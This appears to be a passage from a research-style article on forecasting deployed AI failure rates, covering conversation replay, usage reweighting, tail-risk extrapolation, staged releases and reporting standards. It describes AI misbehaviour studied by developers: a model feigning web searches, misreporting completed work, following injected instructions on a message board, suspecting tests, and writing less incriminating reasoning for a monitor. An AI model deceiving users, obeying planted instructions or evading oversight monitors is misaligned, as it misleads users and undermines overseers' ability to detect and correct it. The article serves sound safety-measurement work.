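1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, and remove identifying details.
2. Cut off each conversation after one of the user's messages.
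3. Have the new model write the next reply.
4. Search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, then have another model count every kind on a fixed list.
5. After the release, count the same things in real conversations and compare.

The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. They compared replaying these conversations with using OpenAI's "challenging prompts", real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. In 13 cases, the rate of a kind of disallowed content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Replaying conversations correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these cases, compared with 7 for the challenging prompts.

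The replay method had more trouble beating a forecast that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's. For GPT-5.4, it beat that forecast in 11 of 20 categories but was no better on average. It helped mainly when behaviour changed a lot, which is when a developer most needs a warning.

Its worst prediction was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later measured 35.2. On a service with 10 million replies a day, the predicted rate would mean 170 cases a day, and the measured rate about 3,500.

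To find the cause, the researchers had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. The users' messages were then the ones it had originally received, so any remaining gap had to come from differences between the simulation and the real product. Those differences caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold. OpenAI says it has since fixed one suspected cause, a difference in how it generated the replies.

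Replayed conversations also look less like tests than traditional evaluations do. Williams and colleagues asked a model to sort transcripts into tests and real use. It labelled as tests at least 98.9% of the transcripts in each group of traditional tests, but only about 5% of real conversations. The rate for replayed conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real ones.

Protecting users' privacy makes the sample less representative. OpenAI used only conversations from people who let it use their data to improve its models. It also excluded temporary chats, business accounts, API traffic and conversations with attached files. People may well save their most sensitive requests for temporary chats. The forecast therefore covers ordinary consumer use better than ChatGPT use as a whole.

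The sample also has to be very large to include rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a replay of 1 million. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and then correcting for the oversampling, as driving researchers do with dangerous traffic.

OpenAI has since used the method in its system cards. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecasts, for example, that about 8.6 replies per 100,000 will break the company's harassment policy. The card reports two statistically significant changes from GPT-5.5, an increase in disallowed sexual content and a decrease in bad mental health responses. But OpenAI tested each category at the 10% level without correcting for the number of categories, so about one unchanged category in ten would look significant by chance. The company also could not check its earlier forecast for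 GPT-5.5 because it had changed the simulation too much since then.

### Replays by outsiders

Outside researchers don't have ChatGPT's logs, but they can replay conversations from WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users agreed to share them. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) replayed about 100,000 of these conversations with five OpenAI models. Their forecasts of failure rates were within a factor of about three of the real rates on average, even though the conversations were two to three years old.

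The average includes six categories connected to agents, such as misrepresenting completed work, for which the errors were about 37 times as large as for the others. WildChat consists mostly of short chats without tools, so it contains few situations in which an agent could fail in these ways.

Sheahan and Carroll also replayed 10,000 of the prompts with 15 models from four companies. They acknowledge that the OpenAI model they used to judge the answers could have favoured other OpenAI models. But someone outside all four companies can use a public set of conversations to repeat the comparison with a different judge.

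### Reweighting test results by measured usage

A tester who can't replay conversations but knows roughly what people use a model for can reweight the test results to match. If a model fails 2% of coding tests and 10% of health tests, and real use is 80% coding and 20% health, the forecast failure rate is 3.6%.

The usage shares need error bars too. *MonitrLLM* (2026) sorted 194 real conversations by request type and found failures in 45 of them, or 23%. If a sample of that size put health questions at 20% of use, the true share could be from about 14% to 26%, and the forecast would range from about 3.1% to 4.1%.

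Small samples are a bigger problem for failure rates within each type of request. Only 8 of the failures in *MonitrLLM* were in coding conversations, and only 12 were in academic research. The researchers also relied partly on users' notes. Users may not have noticed every error, so the researchers consider their count of seven conversations with factual errors a minimum.

Reweighting fails if the test prompts within a category differ from the real ones. For example, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 both had a failure rate of 0.0% on OpenAI's challenging prompts about extremism, but extremist content in real conversations rose from 0.8 per 100,000 replies with GPT-5.2 to 4.6 with GPT-5.4. Reweighting a failure rate of zero still gives zero, so the real failures must have come from requests unlike the ones in the test, perhaps including requests that nobody would have classified as about extremism.

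Measurements of usage also go out of date. Williams and colleagues found that, for a typical category, the failure rate varied more while a single model was deployed than from one model to the next. Changes OpenAI made to the models' instructions may have caused some of this variation, but the researchers suspect that more recent conversations would have given better forecasts.

### Extrapolating from near-failures

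Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model that refuses a harmful request once may answer it on another attempt. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its most likely answer to each request, 1.6% of the answers were harmful. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. For most of the requests it had seemed to handle safely, the model therefore had a small chance of giving a harmful answer.

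Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these small chances to predict failures in a much larger deployment. They call the chance that a given prompt produces the bad behaviour its elicitation probability. The method has four steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability of each prompt in a test set, for example 1,000 prompts.
2. Rank the prompts and keep the ten with the highest probabilities.
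3. Fit a straight line to a transformed version of those probabilities.
4. Extend the line to the number of prompts expected in deployment.

If Q(n) is the elicitation probability that one prompt in n exceeds, the line is:

log(−log Q(n)) = c − k log n

The test data determine c and k. Suppose that one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has one above 10⁻⁴. Testing ten times as many prompts has then divided the exponent by 1.5, from −6 to −4. If each further tenfold increase does the same, the exponent will be about −2.67 for one prompt in 10,000 and −1.78 for one in 100,000. The worst of 100,000 prompts would then produce the behaviour about 1.7% of the time, although the worst of the 1,000 tested prompts produced it only about once in 10,000 tries.

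We can expect a straight line because of extreme value theory, which describes how the largest values in a sample grow as the sample grows, under fairly general conditions. Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of test and deployment sizes, 72% were that close, and about a third of all the forecasts were too low.

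An error of up to a factor of ten in either direction is good for a hundredfold extrapolation but large for a release decision. The line depends on only ten prompts, so a few unusual ones can tilt it. In most of the experiments on dangerous substances, the researchers measured the chance that the model would produce one exact sentence. This takes little computation but misses the same instructions worded differently.

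The method assumes that deployment prompts come from the same source as the test prompts and that users don't adapt to the model's answers. Jones and colleagues had a model write all their prompts from fixed instructions. If real attackers discover a new kind of trick, prompts that use it may have elicitation probabilities far from the fitted line.

Estimating very small elicitation probabilities takes a lot of sampling, and most of the 2026 work is on reducing it. Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They alter the internal activity of a copy of the model so that the copy gives harmful answers more often. To correct for this, they give an answer less weight the more the alteration raised its probability. This matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers could be enough to estimate a probability of about one in 10,000.

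The altered copy has to fail in the same ways as the original. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) warns that if the copy rarely produces some kind of failure that the original does produce, a few answers get enormous weights and the estimate becomes unstable. Similarly, methods that search for triggering prompts often find none for the rarest outputs and estimate their probability as zero, according to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026).

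In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model, not the altered copy. They periodically shift effort towards partly written answers that seem likely to end in a failure.

All of these techniques estimate the probability that a model fails on a particular prompt. Angell and colleagues found that even innocuous rewording could change that probability by several orders of magnitude. Forecasting the failure rate of a whole service therefore requires a representative set of prompts, even if the estimate for each prompt is precise.

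### Releasing a model in stages

A developer can also give a model to a small group first, watch for failures, and expand access only if the failure rate stays low enough. Suppose a service that will have 10 million uses a day first opens to 1% of them for a week, or 700,000 uses. If the monitors find no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 4.3 per million, or 43 failures a day at full scale. That is far lower than the bound of 30,000 a day after testing 1,000 prompts without a failure.

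The calculation assumes that the monitors catch every failure. If they catch only a share r of the failures in n uses, then:

upper bound on the failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ (r × n)

If the monitors catch 60% of failures, the 43 becomes about 71. The developer has to measure that share, r, separately, for instance by planting known failures, because the monitors' records don't include the failures they missed.

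Staging also limits the damage from a bad release. A failure rate of one in 10,000 would cause about 10 failures on the first day of the trial, compared with 1,000 at full scale, and the developer could stop the trial after the first few.

OpenAI released Astra in stages within the company. According to its system card, the model had to pass tests before any internal use, then went through a period of restricted use before more employees could use it as a coding agent. Automated monitors checked all its work with tools and alerted people who could stop it. OpenAI then extended similar monitoring to all outside use of Astra with tools.

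Employees are an unusual first group, though, because they mostly use the model for software work at one company and few of them are trying to misuse it. If no failures appear during the internal stage, that is good evidence that the model is safe for similar engineering work, but much weaker evidence that it is safe for the public. Opening access to a random sample of ordinary users would give a better forecast, although it would expose some of them to the risk earlier.

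Monitoring can also have gaps that the developer doesn't know about. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting, meant only for internal use, that disabled the filters and logging on Anthropic's human feedback platforms. Roughly 50,000 people had access between May 2025 and April 2026. Including those 133 million exchanges would lower the estimated failure rate without adding evidence of safety, because nobody was recording failures there.

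### One flaw, many failures

The formulas above mostly assume that one failure doesn't make another more likely. But millions of people may use the same AI model, and every copy has the same flaws, as in a robotaxi fleet.

Suppose a model gives harmful answers to one request in a million. At 10 million requests a day, it would give about 10 harmful answers a day, and rarely more than 20 by chance. Then someone posts a trick that produces a harmful answer 20% of the time, and people try it 50,000 times in one afternoon. The model gives about 10,000 harmful answers, even though the model itself hasn't changed. An interval calculated from the earlier days was correct for those days, but it didn't account for a sudden change in what people ask.

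A news event or a software update can have the same effect without bad intent. If an update to a popular coding tool adds a phrase to its prompts that makes the model fail, every user of that tool gets the failure at once. The total over a year might match the forecast, but people would have much less time to respond than if the failures had been spread out.

Agents may also influence one another. OpenAI looked for this in its hacking exercises, where GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, speculated about other agents or about contacting them in 43% of a sample of runs, compared with under 4% for Astra. In another test, OpenAI placed improper instructions on a simulated message board. Sol followed them in 52% of runs and Astra in none. If one agent can persuade others to misbehave, one failure could lead to many, and the failure rate of an agent working alone would underestimate the rate in deployment.

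Sharing one model also has an advantage, because the developer can correct a flaw for everyone at once. The failure rate after the correction may be much lower than the earlier record suggests, but the developer has to find the flaw first.

### When a failure rate is the wrong measure

For some safety claims, but not all, an average failure rate misses the risks that matter most, because attackers don't send a random sample of prompts and a catastrophe only has to happen once.

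For common, less serious failures, the rate in everyday use is the better measure. The harm from these failures adds up over many conversations, so multiplying the rate by the amount of use gives a sensible estimate of the total. In *GPT-5.6*, the blogger thezvi is not much concerned that someone can trick a model into a hateful statement, as long as such statements are rare in practice. He therefore welcomes OpenAI's forecasts for real traffic.

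For deliberate attacks, a developer can report how often attackers succeed with a fixed amount of effort. The security company Gray Swan tested OpenAI's models against 1,810 attacks that hide malicious instructions in material an agent reads. OpenAI reports that 15 attempts per scenario gave an estimated 8.5% chance of at least one success against Astra, compared with 27.0% against Sol. This is evidence that Astra is harder to attack in these ways, but it doesn't show that real attackers will succeed 8.5% of the time, because they can choose the scenarios where the model is weakest, try more often or invent new attacks.

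Rates are least useful for a single catastrophic failure. Suppose a service is used 10 million times a day, and its developer wants the chance of a catastrophe to be at most 1% a year. The failure rate per use would have to be below about 3 in a trillion. By the rule of three, showing this would take about 1.1 trillion uses without a catastrophe, or 300 years of the service's operation. No realistic sample could be that large, and the extrapolation methods have been tested only on deployments up to about a thousand times the size of the test.

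A claim that catastrophe is very unlikely therefore has to rest mostly on other evidence, for example that the model lacks the necessary ability, that it has no access to dangerous systems, or that several independent safeguards would all have to fail. OpenAI similarly considers traditional tests better for rare, severe risks and replayed conversations better for risks common enough to appear in ordinary use.

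Mild failures can give some warning of severe ones, because an agent that often ignores small restrictions may also ignore an important one. But the relationship is uncertain, as it is between minor and fatal crashes. A developer could halve the number of mild failures without affecting the cause of a severe one.

### What a safety report should state

Readers need eight pieces of information to judge whether a published failure rate applies to the use they care about. The table lists them and applies them to one result in OpenAI's Astra card, which comes from replaying employees' tasks in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. OpenAI reports that Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol. Misbehaviour counts as serious if a reasonable user would probably not expect it and would strongly object to it.

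| What to state | Question it answers | OpenAI's Codex replay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intended domain | Which uses does the claim cover? | Coding work inside OpenAI |
| Test mix | What did the testers try, and in what proportions? | Past employee tasks, with no breakdown by type of work |
| Deployment mix | What will people use it for? | No forecast of future use, inside or outside the company |
| Exclusions | What did the testers leave out? | Tasks without tool use, and tasks whose files or conversation OpenAI could not reconstruct |
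| Exposure | How many chances to fail were there? | 54,218 tasks for each model, with only the final turn replayed |
| Comparison group | Better or worse than what? | GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks |
| Interval | How much could chance change the result? | Not given in the text for the 53% |
| Untested conditions | Where does the evidence stop? | OpenAI warns that outside use differs from internal use |

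The comparison group is the best part of this result. Both models did the same tasks, so different kinds of work cannot explain the gap. OpenAI also makes the exposure clear, so readers can calculate the confidence interval it left out. Astra had 34 serious flags and Sol had 73. If the flags were independent, the 95% interval for the reduction would be about 30% to 69%, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole reduction. The interval could be wider if several tasks came from the same employee or project, but OpenAI doesn't say how many employees or projects there were.

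Neither model had a flag at the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan. Even if the monitor would have caught every such action, the upper bound on their rate from 54,218 tasks is about 5.5 per 100,000.

That last condition is the main weakness. The monitor judges misbehaviour from the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI says elsewhere in the card that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in that reasoning. Some of the 53% reduction could therefore come from failures the monitor missed. For missed failures to explain the whole reduction, the monitor would have to catch Astra's serious failures less than half as often as Sol's (34 ÷ 73 ≈ 0.47). That would be a large drop, and OpenAI doesn't give the catch rates for these tasks that would show whether it happened.

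Astra also showed signs of suspecting a test in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model mentioned this suspicion, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. Stated suspicion therefore doesn't explain the improvement, though unstated suspicion might. The replay was fairly realistic. A model asked to pick the real transcript from a pair wrongly chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time, while guessing would give 50%.

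The result is good evidence that, as far as the monitor can detect, Astra misbehaves less often than Sol on the kind of coding work OpenAI's employees do. It is weak evidence about how often either model will misbehave for outside customers, as OpenAI acknowledges. OpenAI could strengthen the forecast by publishing how often the same monitor flagged Astra in employees' real tasks after the release.
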